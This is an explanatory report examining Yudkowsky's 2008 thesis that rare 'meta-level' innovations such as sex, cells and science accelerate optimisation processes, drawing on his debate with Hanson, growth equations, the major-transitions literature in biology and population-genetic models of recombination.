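# Major transitions and changes in the process of innovation, in evolution and technology

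## The claim that a steady process yields accelerating results

Natural selection and human invention both produce working designs, and both seem to have done so at an increasing pace. For most of the history of life on Earth, nearly every organism was a single cell, and animals, with their eyes, limbs and nervous systems, appeared only late in the record. For most of prehistory, people made stone tools that changed little from one millennium to the next, and almost all the kinds of machine now in use were invented in the last three centuries. Biologists call an event a major transition when it created a new level of individual, as when cells combined into bodies, or a new way of storing and passing on information. Economists and historians of technology list similar turning points, and most of their lists include farming, writing and the Industrial Revolution.

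Explanations of the acceleration differ over what changed. Earlier results may have made later ones easier to reach. The number of organisms, or of inventors, may have grown. Or the way new designs arise may have changed a few times, for instance when organisms began to reproduce sexually or when people began to test ideas by experiment.

In June 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the process of innovation stayed almost the same for very long periods, while its results accelerated because each made others possible. He also proposed that a handful of innovations changed the process itself and began faster periods. He was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, about how quickly an artificial intelligence might improve itself. The historical claim does not depend on that argument, and evidence from biology, archaeology and economics bears on it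 directly.

### Products, process and the protected level

The account starts from the idea of an optimisation process, which finds designs that are very unlikely to arise by chance. Natural selection and human invention are both examples. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, explained the idea with a car. If its parts were jumbled at random, almost no arrangement would travel at all, let alone as well as the car did. An optimisation process reliably finds the rare arrangements that work. "Searching" and "finding" are shorthand, since nothing in natural selection looks for anything. Yudkowsky granted that this description is approximate, because neither evolution nor any human being has a consistent set of preferences.

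The account then distinguishes object-level from meta-level innovations. An object-level innovation is a new product, such as an eye or a steam engine, that leaves the way of searching unchanged. A meta-level innovation changes how the process searches for, keeps or selects designs. In biology the products are far more complicated than the process. A cat's anatomy, for example, is far more complicated than natural selection among sexual organisms, which Yudkowsky summarized as "mutate, recombine, reproduce". Sex counts as a meta-level innovation because it added recombination, the mixing of genes from different individuals into one genome. Yudkowsky also put cells and DNA in this class, and said a good programmer would think of improvements of this sort within ten minutes of considering the problem.

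Animals with brains can learn, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies, and a beaver that builds dams could not work out how to build a hive. Humans design an enormous range of things, and language and writing let their results accumulate over generations. This makes human invention a second optimisation process beside natural selection, and a much faster one. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

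In both evolution and technology, the products do not change one part of the process, called the protected level. Yudkowsky compared it to an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions in other programs and does not change however elaborate they become. Adaptations accumulate and make further adaptations possible, but the cycle of mutation and selection stays the same. Discoveries also accumulate, but the people who make them have the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Advice on how to think changes the brain only superficially. The first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, did not start reasoning by it as a result.

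Science is hard to classify here, since it is a product of human brains and also a way of producing more. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints a December 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky addressed this by splitting the work behind a bridge into five levels. Natural selection built the brain, the brain's circuitry does the thinking, methods such as science and mathematics (which he called metaknowledge) guide the thinking, the thinking produces knowledge of gravity, and the bridge comes last. On this scheme, science changes how people search while the brain itself stays fixed. Protection is then a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky conceded that the boundaries between the levels are "semi-arbitrary".

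One reader of the original post, *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), doubted that the brain is protected at all. Blind people learn to find their way by echoes and use their visual cortex for braille, and the hippocampus, which serves memory and navigation, grows in taxi drivers. These cases are consistent with the thesis if the protected level is the rule by which a brain rewires itself, rather than the wiring that the rule produces.

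The same reader also doubted that natural selection is simple. The rest of the ecosystem and the physical surroundings determine which animals survive, and simulations that supply mutation and selection in a bare environment, such as the program Tierra, tend to peter out. This objection is harder to accommodate, because if the environment is part of the process, the process changes whenever its organisms change, and there may be no long period in which it stays the same. The thesis therefore needs a narrower definition of the process, as only the way variants arise, persist and get sorted.

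### Four claims

Yudkowsky's own image is of a creature that leaps from island to island. Good islands tend to lie next to better ones, so the creature does better and better, although its legs never change. Very occasionally something changes the legs. Taken apart, the image contains four claims:

- (a) The process is steady within an epoch, an epoch being a period during which one takes the process to stay the same.
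- (b) Its products accelerate all the same, because object-level innovations open the way to others.
- (c) Few innovations alter the process.
- (d) Change is faster after each of those few than it was before.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Products might accelerate only because more people work on them, in which case (a) would still hold but (b) would be false. Changes of process might be powerful and common, or weak and rare.

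Claim (a) needs a distinction between effort and process rate, which the 2008 essay leaves implicit. Effort is the amount of searching done, such as the number of organisms or researchers, so a country that trains twice as many engineers doubles its effort. The process rate is the yield per unit of effort at a given stock of earlier results, and it rises if the country teaches its existing engineers a better method. Yudkowsky wrote that optimisers had generated "a constant optimization pressure", which, taken literally, requires both effort and the process rate to be constant. He assumed that both were roughly constant for natural selection among sexual, many-celled organisms. Nobody could assume this for human history, because the population has grown so much. The defensible form of (a) holds the process rate constant and lets effort vary.

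Yudkowsky supported (b) by pointing to human ancestry. If better brains had become steadily harder to evolve, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yet *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to follow *Homo erectus* as *erectus* had taken to follow *Homo habilis*. The human brain is also only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size. He inferred that returns had not diminished and had probably increased a little, though he noted that others dispute whether brain evolution sped up at all. This evidence is thin because it comes from a few steps in a single lineage, the one in which brains happened to keep improving.

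Claim (c) has a better argument behind it, at least for biology. A variant spreads if its carriers leave more offspring soon, not because it will speed up evolution a thousand generations later, so a change to the process of evolution disappears unless it also brings some quick advantage. By this argument, meta-level innovations would be rare however powerful they were. A commenter on *Optimization and the Singularity* raised the possibility that they are rare because they are "not such a big win" and most changes at that level break things. Rarity is consistent with both explanations, so evidence for (c) does not support (d).

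Another commenter gave a reason to expect (d) to weaken over time. If a task has a best possible procedure, each improvement leaves less room for the next. For example, programmers once sorted lists by methods whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, and then found methods whose time grows only a little faster than the length. That progress doesn't imply that they will one day sort any list in a fixed time.

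### The thesis as an equation

Let A stand for the stock of results so far, N for effort and r for the process rate. The thesis then takes this form:

dA/dt = r · N · A^φ

The left side is the rate at which new results arrive. The feedback exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly earlier results help or hinder new ones. Economists use nearly the same equation for technology. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the flow of new ideas as R^λ · A^φ, where R is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may find less than twice as much. Setting λ to 1 and adding r gives the version above.

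With r and N held fixed, φ determines how output changes as the stock of past results, A, grows. When φ is negative, past results make new ones harder to find, and output falls. When φ = 0, past results have no effect, and new ones arrive at a constant rate. When φ is between 0 and 1, past results help, but less than in proportion to their number, so output rises while the stock's percentage growth rate falls. When φ = 1, output is proportional to the stock, which grows exponentially at a constant percentage rate. When φ is above 1, the percentage rate itself rises, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. With φ = 3/2, r = 2, N = 1 and a starting stock of 1, that happens at t = 1. No real process does this, so a φ above 1 can describe only a limited period of history.

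Claim (b) therefore requires only that φ be greater than 0. Yudkowsky's illustration was a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $10, $20, $30 in total as the years pass (φ = 0), while an owner who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth (φ = 1). He described the evolution of brains as "linear or mildly accelerating" and the progress of human knowledge and technology as exponential or slightly faster. The second description does not imply that φ was 1 or more, because in human history effort grew along with results. For example, if better tools feed more people, so that N rises as the square root of A, then a φ of only 1/2 yields exponential growth.

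For example, suppose N = 1, φ = 1/2 and r = 2, with A = 1 at the start. Then dA/dt = 2√A, which has the solution A = (1 + t)². Output, the rate of change of A, is 2(1 + t). It rises from 2 per period at the start to 20 per period at t = 9, when the stock has reached 100, although the process itself has not changed. Over the same time, output falls from 200% of the stock to 20%, so a chart of growth rates would show a slowdown even as new results arrive faster.

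Now suppose that at t = 9 an innovation like sex or science doubles r. Output jumps from 20 to 40 per period. From then on √A grows by 2 per period instead of 1, so the stock at t = 10 is 12² = 144 instead of 11² = 121. This is the simplest form of claim (d), a sudden bend in a curve that was already bending upwards. The old process would also have reached an output of 40, at t = 19, so high output late in a record doesn't show that the process changed. Only the sharpness of the bend could show that, and gaps or errors in dating can easily blur it.

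Yudkowsky's account of effort was less simple than the equation. He guessed that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size when the population is so small that some mutations don't appear in a given generation. Each tenfold increase in population would then add the same amount of speed, up to a ceiling. He said he was only "eyeballing" it and suggested a laboratory test.

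### What a record of results leaves open

Even a perfect record of A would not show whether the process had changed, because r and N appear in the equation only as a product. Doubling effort with a larger workforce at t = 9 gives the same 144 at t = 10 as doubling the process rate with a better method, and the same stock at every later date.

A change in φ is almost as hard to recognise. If φ rises from 0.50 to about 0.65 at t = 9 and r stays the same, output again jumps from 20 to 40. The stock at t = 10 is then about 145, against 144 for the doubled r. By t = 19 the gap is wider, at roughly 1,220 against 900, but one could tell the two changes apart only with a long, clean series. The distinction matters for the thesis because Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that science and professional specialisation had "changed the exponents" of progress, which is a claim about φ. The phrase in his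 June essay, "everything proceeds faster from there", would fit a higher r equally well.

The smooth part of the curve is no less ambiguous. Each of the following histories produces exactly A = (1 + t)².

| Feedback exponent φ | Effort N | Process rate r | Cause of the rising output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | constant at 1 | constant at 2 | earlier results help later ones |
| 0 | grows as 1 + t | constant at 2 | more searching |
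| 0 | constant at 1 | grows as 2(1 + t) | a steadily improving process |
| 1 | shrinks as 1/(1 + t) | constant at 2 | strong help from earlier results, partly offset by shrinking effort |

The top row gives Yudkowsky's account. Claim (a) would be false if a steadily improving process produced the curve, and claim (b) would be false if more searching produced it.

This problem arises in practice with computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. The curve alone suggests a constant process with φ = 1, but Jones reports that the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. If improvements had stayed as easy to find, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. For the productivity of the whole US economy, Jones estimates φ at about −2, assuming λ = 1. This estimate counts against claim (b), because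 it means that past improvements made further ones harder and that growth came from increasing research effort.

Measuring N would settle much of this, but it is seldom easy. In computer chess, one of the cases in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), effort might mean the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. When a field is young, the narrower count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base. Ideas from neighbouring fields and the computing power available for experiments also contribute. Any measure of effort should at least make the equation fit the record of results better than it would with effort left out. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure does this.

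Whether results accelerate can also depend on the unit chosen for A. If one measures results in the worked example by √A, the stock is 1 + t, which does not accelerate. Erdil and colleagues face this problem with measures of efficiency, where it may be unclear whether to use the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential. They choose the version in which exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponentially growing results. For a technology, one can also use a quantity that users care about, such as transistors per chip. Organisms have no such quantity, and much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky arose from this lack.

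### Hanson's reading: "meta-level determinism"

Hanson's own view of history rested on population and the use of resources, and was largely agnostic about which innovations lay behind the great changes. Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, set out to make Yudkowsky's account comparable with that view by drawing predictions from it. He took the account to mean that innovations at three levels govern the growth rate of capability, in this order of importance:

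1. A new dominant optimisation process: natural selection, then human brains with culture, then perhaps a full artificial intelligence.
2. Improvements to such a process behind its protected level: cells and sex in biology, writing and science among humans.
3. Object-level innovations that open the path to others.

If so, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and the start of human culture. Much smaller jumps should come with cells, sex, writing and science, and all other jumps should be smaller still.

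Hanson first checked this ranking against five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single cells with a nucleus, sexual organisms, and animals. Perhaps two of the five belong to the second level and none to the first. The beginning of human culture should be far more dramatic than any of them, but it is hardly noticeable by comparison. A commenter thought this understated the effect of humans, who arrived in North America at roughly the time its large animals disappeared. Hanson gave the test little weight because the fossil record is poor, and concluded only that the data do not strongly support the ranking.

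Hanson put more weight on the recent past. The growth rate rose by similar proportions at each of the last three great transitions, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, although Yudkowsky's ranking would make the first by far the strongest. Hanson also thought the ranking committed Yudkowsky to the view that writing led to farming and scientific thinking led to industry, and he rejected both claims. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did not help with farming. He thought it more plausible that farming began once people had learned enough about managing plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that industry arose from networks of science-like specialists, which could form only once the economy reached a critical scale and density.

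Hanson explains farming through A in the equation, arguing that knowledge accumulated until it passed a threshold, with no prior change of process. His explanation of industry, a network of specialists, is partly compatible with Yudkowsky's. Such a network is a way of organising the search for new designs, so it is a meta-level innovation by the definition given earlier, and Yudkowsky names professional specialisation as one in his essay of December 2008. Their remaining disagreement is whether the change of process set off the growth or growth first had to make the change possible.

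Hanson allowed that meta-level innovations are probably stronger than others, all else equal, but objected that the correlation looked much weaker than Yudkowsky needed. The June essay doesn't rank the sizes of the jumps in this way, so Yudkowsky may not be committed to all of the predictions. But the essay does say that a few changes of process structure the epochs of life and that things go faster after each, so it is fair to read claim (d) as implying that speed-ups and changes of process should coincide.

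### Yudkowsky's replies

In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint beneath Hanson's essay, Yudkowsky said he felt a little "overinterpreted", because farming had not crossed his mind as a major innovation. He then sketched how it might fit. Evolution gave humans language and the ability to plan. They noticed that sown seeds grow and told their children, which had no direct significance for optimisation. Some regions came to hold a hundred times as many people, all solving problems, though perhaps slightly less well than before because they were badly fed. Surplus crops then supported tax collectors, specialists and cities, where people invented writing. In this account, farming is an object-level innovation that greatly raised N and, through its consequences, eventually changed the process too.

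Hanson asked in reply why we should expect a future change of process to cause a speed-up if the great speed-ups of the past had no particular connection with changes of process.

Yudkowsky's fuller reply is in two essays of 21 November 2008, both in the same book. He first objected to measuring the thesis by population or output. In his example, a new kind of wolf that spends 10% more energy to hunt 20% better would displace the old kind, and the land would then support fewer wolves. Better weapons also count as inventions, and if anything they reduce the population. He had in mind the speed at which new adaptations replace old ones after conditions change. He expected sex to speed up this replacement and to raise the limit on how much genetic information a lineage can maintain against harmful mutation. He did not expect either effect to be easy to see in fossils.

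He added that biologists had long ago given up simple measures of evolutionary progress. In 1966 the evolutionist George Williams asked how one would compare a mammal with a frog, whose genes must specify a tadpole as well. The "lowly" liver fluke takes on a series of different bodies as it moves through water, snails, grass and sheep. If A is measured by complexity, it is unclear which stage of life to measure.

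The second reply was that an object-level innovation can be arbitrarily large. Yudkowsky divided the speed of an optimisation process into three parts. "Slope" is the number and quality of improvements within reach, "resources" is the amount of searching, and "efficiency" is how much search power a given amount of resources yields. These correspond roughly to A^φ, N and r. An innovation that opens a rich new region of designs raises the slope without changing the process. In his account, the first animals did this when cells with the same genes took on different tasks. He thought the process changed little between the first sexual animals and the first humans, although brains improved a great deal in that time.

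The worked example supports him. If a single brilliant invention at t = 9 raises the stock from 100 to 400 while the process rate r stays at 2, output rises to 2√400 = 40, the same jump that doubling r would give. A sudden and lasting speed-up is therefore not enough to identify a meta-level innovation, and the absence of any such innovation at one of Hanson's fossil events does not refute the thesis. Only claim (d) predicts a speed-up, and it does so only when the process changes. It does not imply that every recorded speed-up came from such a change.

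His third point was about definitions. A cell encloses a set of genes in one boundary, so that they survive or die together and keep the benefits of their own chemistry. That mostly improves the slope, and it seemed to him "a matter of taste" whether it also counts as a change of process. DNA separated information storage from the cell's chemical work, which made new designs possible. It also copied information more accurately, which does change the process. He suggested that perhaps anything that transforms the search this drastically should count as meta-level.

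That suggestion would make the thesis useless as a historical claim. If a large enough effect makes an innovation meta-level, then meta-level innovations have large effects by definition, and (d) cannot be false. Even without it, the replies make the thesis hard to test, because a defender can attribute any slow-down after a change of process to a poor neighbourhood of designs, and any speed-up without such a change to a rich one. Hanson objected in a comment that if Yudkowsky could not connect these abstractions to the historical record, he needed some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how much weight one wants to put on them, since a broad qualitative question needs a much looser fit than a forecast of growth rates.

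The four claims need not be this loose. Before looking at what happened to the pace of change, one can classify an innovation by whether it changes how variants arise, persist or get selected. Sex then counts as meta-level and the eye does not, whatever the fossils show about pace. DNA counts because of its accurate copying. Claim (d) compares speeds at equal effort and equal stock. Those conditions almost never occur in history, but an experimenter can create them by starting two populations from the same ancestor at the same size and letting only one of them recombine.

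By the end of November the two men were closer than the titles of their posts suggest. Hanson proposed they agree that the force of an innovation depends on "a lot more than whether it is 'meta'", and accepted that such innovations may well be larger than others on average. Yudkowsky had already denied that an innovation's impact is proportional to how meta-level it is. In that form, claim (d) is a statement about an average, which is hard to estimate from history alone because claim (c) allows only a handful of cases.

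## Which biological transitions changed how evolution works

In his June 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that biologists organise whole histories of life around sex, cells and DNA, and argued that this shows such innovations are both powerful and rare. The inference works only if biologists chose those events because they changed how evolution works. Biologists have used two criteria, and many now want to keep only the one less relevant to his thesis.

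### The 1995 list and its two criteria

The standard classification comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Their list, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* reproduces, has eight entries:

1. from replicating molecules to replicating molecules in compartments
2. from independent replicators to chromosomes
3. from RNA to DNA and protein
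4. from prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) to eukaryotes (cells with one)
5. from asexual to sexual populations
6. from single-celled to many-celled organisms
7. from solitary individuals to colonies
8. from primate societies to human societies with language

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave two descriptions of what these events have in common. In many of them, things that used to reproduce on their own could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as happened to the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the eukaryotic cell with energy. The events also changed how organisms store and transmit information. Some events fit one description much better than the other, and the biologist David Queller remarked in a review that their book was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation.

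Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not intend their list to collect the most important events in the history of life. Herron (2021) points out in *What are the major transitions?* that they deliberately left out the move onto land, vision, flight and warm blood. Yudkowsky would call all four object-level innovations, so to that extent the original list and the thesis divide history in the same way.

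### Szathmáry's revision

*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) kept both criteria but cut the list to seven: protocells, the genetic code together with the prokaryotic cell, the eukaryotic cell, plastids, multicellularity, animal societies with sterile castes, and human societies with language. Plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, are new to the list. They descend from bacteria that a larger cell engulfed. Chromosomes and sex are no longer listed separately.

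Szathmáry treated transitions as sequences of stages, adopting the biologist Andrew Bourke's division into formation, maintenance and transformation. For protocells, networks of molecules first cooperate on mineral surfaces, then genes move into compartments, and then chromosomes form. For many-celled organisms, cells first stick together because size is an advantage, then the group comes to regulate cell division, and finally it sets aside a germ line, the only cells that produce the next generation. This makes changes of process harder to count, because the total depends on where one divides a long sequence.

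The revision also relies on a distinction between limited and unlimited heredity. Heredity is limited when a system can pass on only a few types, far fewer than there are individuals, and unlimited when the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60. Szathmáry thinks new inheritance systems start out limited and later become unlimited, and that this happened with genes, language and epigenetic inheritance, by which a dividing cell passes on which of its genes are active. A process with limited heredity soon runs out of new results, so the stock A in the previous section's equation stops growing whatever the process rate. This part of Szathmáry's theory comes closest to Yudkowsky's.

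Szathmáry gave two main reasons for no longer counting sex as a separate transition. First, mating pairs do not become parts of a higher unit, as cells become parts of a body, and they do not produce new mating pairs. Second, sex seems to have arisen along with the eukaryotic cell. Meiosis, the cell division that shuffles and halves the genes, goes back to the common ancestor of living eukaryotes, and some archaea (prokaryotes related to the cell that took in the mitochondrion) fuse, recombine and split. He left open whether this change would last, because nobody has a detailed account of how the eukaryotic cell arose.

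Neither of Szathmáry's reasons for demoting sex concerns how recombination affects evolution, and he even suspected that eukaryotes could not have arisen or survived without meiosis. The demotion is therefore not evidence against Yudkowsky's view of sex.

### Critics who want one criterion

McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, asked what is supposed to increase in a sequence from bacteria to people. Such sequences resemble the Great Chain of Being, the ancient ranking of organisms from lowest to highest, and may reflect little more than our interest in ourselves. They called the major transitions framework "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual" (quoted by Herron).

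Herron agreed and proposed defining a major transition as one that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning things that vary, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. He compared the problem to the reclassification of Pluto, which astronomers stopped calling a planet so that generalisations about planets would hold for all of them. Under his definition, plastids, lichens and the most integrated colonial animals, such as the Portuguese man o' war, qualify, but the genetic code and language do not.

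Mating pairs mostly don't qualify as individuals in their own right, because mates have conflicting interests and one can die while the other lives on. In some anglerfish, a male half a million times smaller than the female fuses with her permanently, but even then the female often has several mates. Herron treats sex as a borderline case, whereas the biologist Richard Michod considers the reproductive pair the real individual in species that can reproduce only sexually.

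West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, define major transitions in a similar way. They require that the parts depend on one another to reproduce and have almost no conflict, and they leave out the genetic code, sex and language. They judge that human groups meet neither condition. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, adds that people, unlike the cells of a body, belong to many overlapping groups at once and can usually switch from one specialised job to another. He does not doubt that human societies were a major event, but he treats the mode of inheritance as irrelevant to his question. For this report's thesis, inheritance is the main reason human societies matter.

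Szathmáry defends the double criterion by arguing that the two kinds of change tend to go together. An insect colony needs signalling, and a body with many types of cell needs epigenetic inheritance so that liver cells produce liver cells. But this sort of inheritance works mainly inside the new individual. It helps to build a body, and need not change how bodies pass genes to their offspring.

The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution – a philosophy-of-science perspective*, also prefers to count only the transitions that produced new kinds of individuals. He finds "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" an unclear notion, and thinks the shorter list is more likely to pick out events that are alike by nature. Even then, he is unsure that one theory can cover them all. Some principles probably apply to every case: joining must have benefited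 the parts in the short run, something must have limited cheating, and selection between groups must have come to outweigh selection within them. But these principles cannot explain how the first protocell compartments formed or what they were made of, and that explanation may have no parallel in insect colonies.

His doubt applies with more force to the thesis, which uses a single word, "meta-level", for events as different as DNA and science.

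### Three questions for each case

A biological transition counts as a meta-level innovation if it changed how heritable variants arise, how offspring inherit them, or how selection sorts them.

For the third question, only a change in the units that selection acts on, or in how the survival and reproduction of those units are linked, should count. Almost any adaptation changes what selection favours. For example, good eyesight in predators makes camouflage more valuable to their prey.

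Cells qualify under the third question. Early genes copied themselves inaccurately, and the chemist Manfred Eigen had shown that selection cannot preserve a long sequence if copying is too inaccurate. Early life would therefore have been limited to short, separate genes that competed with each other. Szathmáry's "stochastic corrector" model shows how compartments could hold such genes together. Each compartment contains a small number of genes of several kinds and grows best when they are balanced. A gene that copies itself too fast becomes more common inside its compartment, but it upsets the balance and slows the compartment's growth. When a compartment divides, some daughters get a better mix than others by chance, and these multiply faster. Selection among compartments therefore limits the spread of genes that copy themselves too fast.

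In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky (2008) treated whether cells are a meta-level innovation as a matter of taste, but said that anyone who counts sex as meta-level should count cells too. A commenter objected that cells may have spread simply because confining chemicals to a small space speeds up reactions, which would make them an object-level innovation. This objection is mistaken because the reason an innovation spread is separate from what it did afterwards. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* makes the same distinction about chromosomes, which may have spread simply because they improved efficiency and stability, even though they greatly widened what could evolve.

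For the genetic code, by which cells translate genes into proteins, the answer to the first two questions is yes. Before the code existed, RNA had to both store information and do the cell's chemical work. More kinds of base, the chemical units that make up an RNA sequence, would have made RNA a better catalyst but caused more copying errors, so the number of bases was a compromise. Proteins removed this constraint because cells build them from genes instead of copying them. A mutation could then change a protein without making the gene harder to copy. Szathmáry argues that the code also created a new unit. If two cell lineages with partly different codes merged, their proteins would come to need both sets of amino acids, and neither translation system could work alone again. Herron does not think this produced a new individual.

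DNA should be considered separately from the genetic code, although the 1995 list and Yudkowsky both group them together. DNA made copying more accurate, which lets a lineage maintain more information. But accuracy comes in degrees, and every gene that raises or lowers the mutation rate passes the test. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post mentioned the venom genes of cone shells, which mutate very fast, presumably under genetic control. If so, this is a meta-level innovation too, and nobody knows how many others there are. Claim (c), that few innovations alter the process, is then true only of large alterations. For claim (d) to remain testable, "large" can't be defined as "had large consequences later".

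Sex changed how evolution works on any reading of that phrase, because it lets variants that arose in different lineages combine in one descendant. Models and experiments are needed to determine how much this speeds up adaptation. It is less clear that sex was a single event. Bacteria also exchange genes, though not to reproduce, and Szathmáry argues that they need this exchange. Fast-growing strains lose genes they don't currently need and have to recover them from other bacteria when conditions change. Before chromosomes existed, however, the same exchange would probably have been harmful, because parasitic genes could have spread from cell to cell. A change of process can evidently slow evolution in one setting and help it in another, which claim (d) does not take into account.

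Whether multicellularity changed how evolution works depends on how the process is defined. If it is only the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction, Yudkowsky is right that the first animals left it unchanged. But selection also came to act on groups of cells. In a scheme that Szathmáry takes from Okasha's earlier work, a group's fitness is at first just the average fitness of its cells. By the end, the group has a fitness of its own, and a cell may contribute to it without leaving any descendants in the next generation. On the third question, this is a change of process, but it doesn't obviously speed anything up. A body of a million cells is one trial for selection, whereas a million independent cells were a million trials, so the shift lowers effort, N.

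Nervous systems fail all three questions when applied to genes. What an animal learns does not enter its genes, and although brains influence mate choice, that changes only what selection favours. Szathmáry classes nervous systems, along with the vertebrate immune system, as "filial transitions", in which a new Darwinian system arises inside an existing organism. He regards their origin as a major unsolved problem.

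Language raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it transformed how culture is transmitted without changing how genes are. Szathmáry credits language with unlimited heredity and writes of human evolution that "it is culture where the main action is going on". Whether language counts as meta-level depends on which process is meant, and Yudkowsky treats human invention as a second process.

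| Innovation | Changes how variants arise? | Changes inheritance? | Changes how selection sorts? | New kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | no | genes pass on in sets | yes, whole sets of genes | yes |
| Genetic code | yes, through proteins | yes | no | disputed |
| DNA | fewer copying errors | more information survives | no | no |
| Sex | yes, by recombination | yes, two parents | genes less tied to their neighbours | at most partly |
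| Multicellularity | no | mainly within the body | yes, bodies instead of cells | yes |
| Nervous systems | no | no | no | no |
| Language | for culture only | for culture only | for culture only | disputed |

### Why the biologists' list is not direct support

The two categories overlap for cells and, on the broader definition, for multicellularity, but otherwise they differ. Herron compared eight versions of the list, including his own. All eight include the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity and animal societies, but only three include sex and only two include the genetic code. Yet Yudkowsky wrote "Meh, so what" about single-celled eukaryotes and called sex "the archetypal example of a rare meta-level innovation".

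Szathmáry calls the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes the biggest known discontinuity in evolution. He reports a growing consensus that mitochondria explain it, by supplying enough energy per gene for cells to experiment with many more genes. Under the thesis, extra energy makes more designs reachable but doesn't change the search procedure. The eukaryotic cell still passes the test because it joined two lineages into one unit, but becoming a single unit may have little to do with its success.

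*The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* proposes that each transition in which new kinds of entity appear explosively marks a boundary between two qualitatively different evolutionary processes. If this were established, Yudkowsky could cite such transitions directly as evidence for his thesis. But the idea came largely from an analogy with modern cosmology, so it is a hypothesis that needs the same evidence as his thesis.

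Even a perfect match between the categories would provide no evidence about speed, because neither of the 1995 criteria involves it. A rise in complexity would not provide much evidence either. The first organisms were about as simple as life can be, so random change alone would have raised average complexity, as both Szathmáry and Okasha note.

Szathmáry's main list also leaves out most of the cases that met the usual conditions but did not lead to a great diversification of species. He puts these in a side column of "limited transitions". Multicellularity arose more than 20 times, by his count, but produced spectacular forms only in plants, animals and fungi. Because only those three lineages get a main entry, the list is not evidence that a change of process usually has large effects. Herron's rule is better suited to that question because it includes transitions regardless of their effects.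 If multicellularity does count as a change of process, most of its origins had modest results.

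## Mathematical models of how much sex speeds up evolution

Sex is the clearest biological case of an innovation that changed how evolution works, so it is the best test of claim (d), that change is faster after such an innovation. A mathematical model can compare two populations that differ only in whether they recombine, which is almost never possible with historical evidence. In most of these models sex speeds up adaptation, but the advantage ranges from almost nothing to a factor of several thousand, depending on population size, the number of sites under selection and how those sites interact.

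### Two mutations in separate lineages

Suppose A and B are useful mutations at different places in the genome, and an individual with both does better than an individual with only one. In an asexual species, each offspring inherits its genes from a single parent. If A arises in one individual and B in another, their descendants compete, and neither line can inherit the other's mutation. If the A line wins, B dies out, and the species gets both only if B arises again in the A line. An asexual lineage must therefore acquire its useful mutations one after another.

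With sex, a carrier of A can mate with a carrier of B. If each parent has one copy of every gene and the two genes lie on different chromosomes, about a quarter of the offspring will have both mutations. Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller pointed out this advantage in the early 1930s, as Desai and the physicist Daniel Fisher recount in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*. In an asexual population, the lineages carrying A and B compete, which biologists call clonal interference. Such a population can still combine the mutations if B arises in a carrier of A while A is spreading. The double mutant can then overtake all other lineages, but its lineage had to acquire A and B one after the other.

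Recombination also separates useful mutations from harmful ones. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a useful one may well arise in a genome that already has several bad ones. Without sex, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% will usually die out if it arises in an individual whose fitness is 3% below average. With sex, some of its copies soon end up in better genomes. Recombination also brings several harmful mutations together in some individuals, so one individual's failure to reproduce removes several at once.

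### How speed depends on population size

Let N be the number of individuals, U the rate at which useful mutations arise per individual per generation, and s the advantage that each one gives. Most new mutations, even useful ones, die out by chance while they are rare. In Desai and Fisher's model, a useful mutation survives this stage with a probability of about s, so one that will survive appears every 1/(NUs) generations. It then takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to spread.

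For example, suppose each beneficial mutation raises fitness by 1% (s) and such mutations arise in one in a million births (U). In a population of 10,000, a successful mutation appears about every 10,000 generations and spreads in about 460. One mutation has nearly always taken over before the next arises, so sex has nothing to combine. In a population of 100 million, a mutation that would succeed on its own appears about every generation and would take about 1,400 generations to spread. More than a thousand would be spreading at once, and without sex most of them must fail.

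In this model, the fitness of a small population rises by NUs² per generation, so doubling the population doubles the speed of evolution. In a large asexual population, speed grows only as the logarithm of N and of U, so each tenfold increase in either adds roughly the same small amount. This differs from Yudkowsky's guess that speed would grow logarithmically in small populations and reach a ceiling in large ones.

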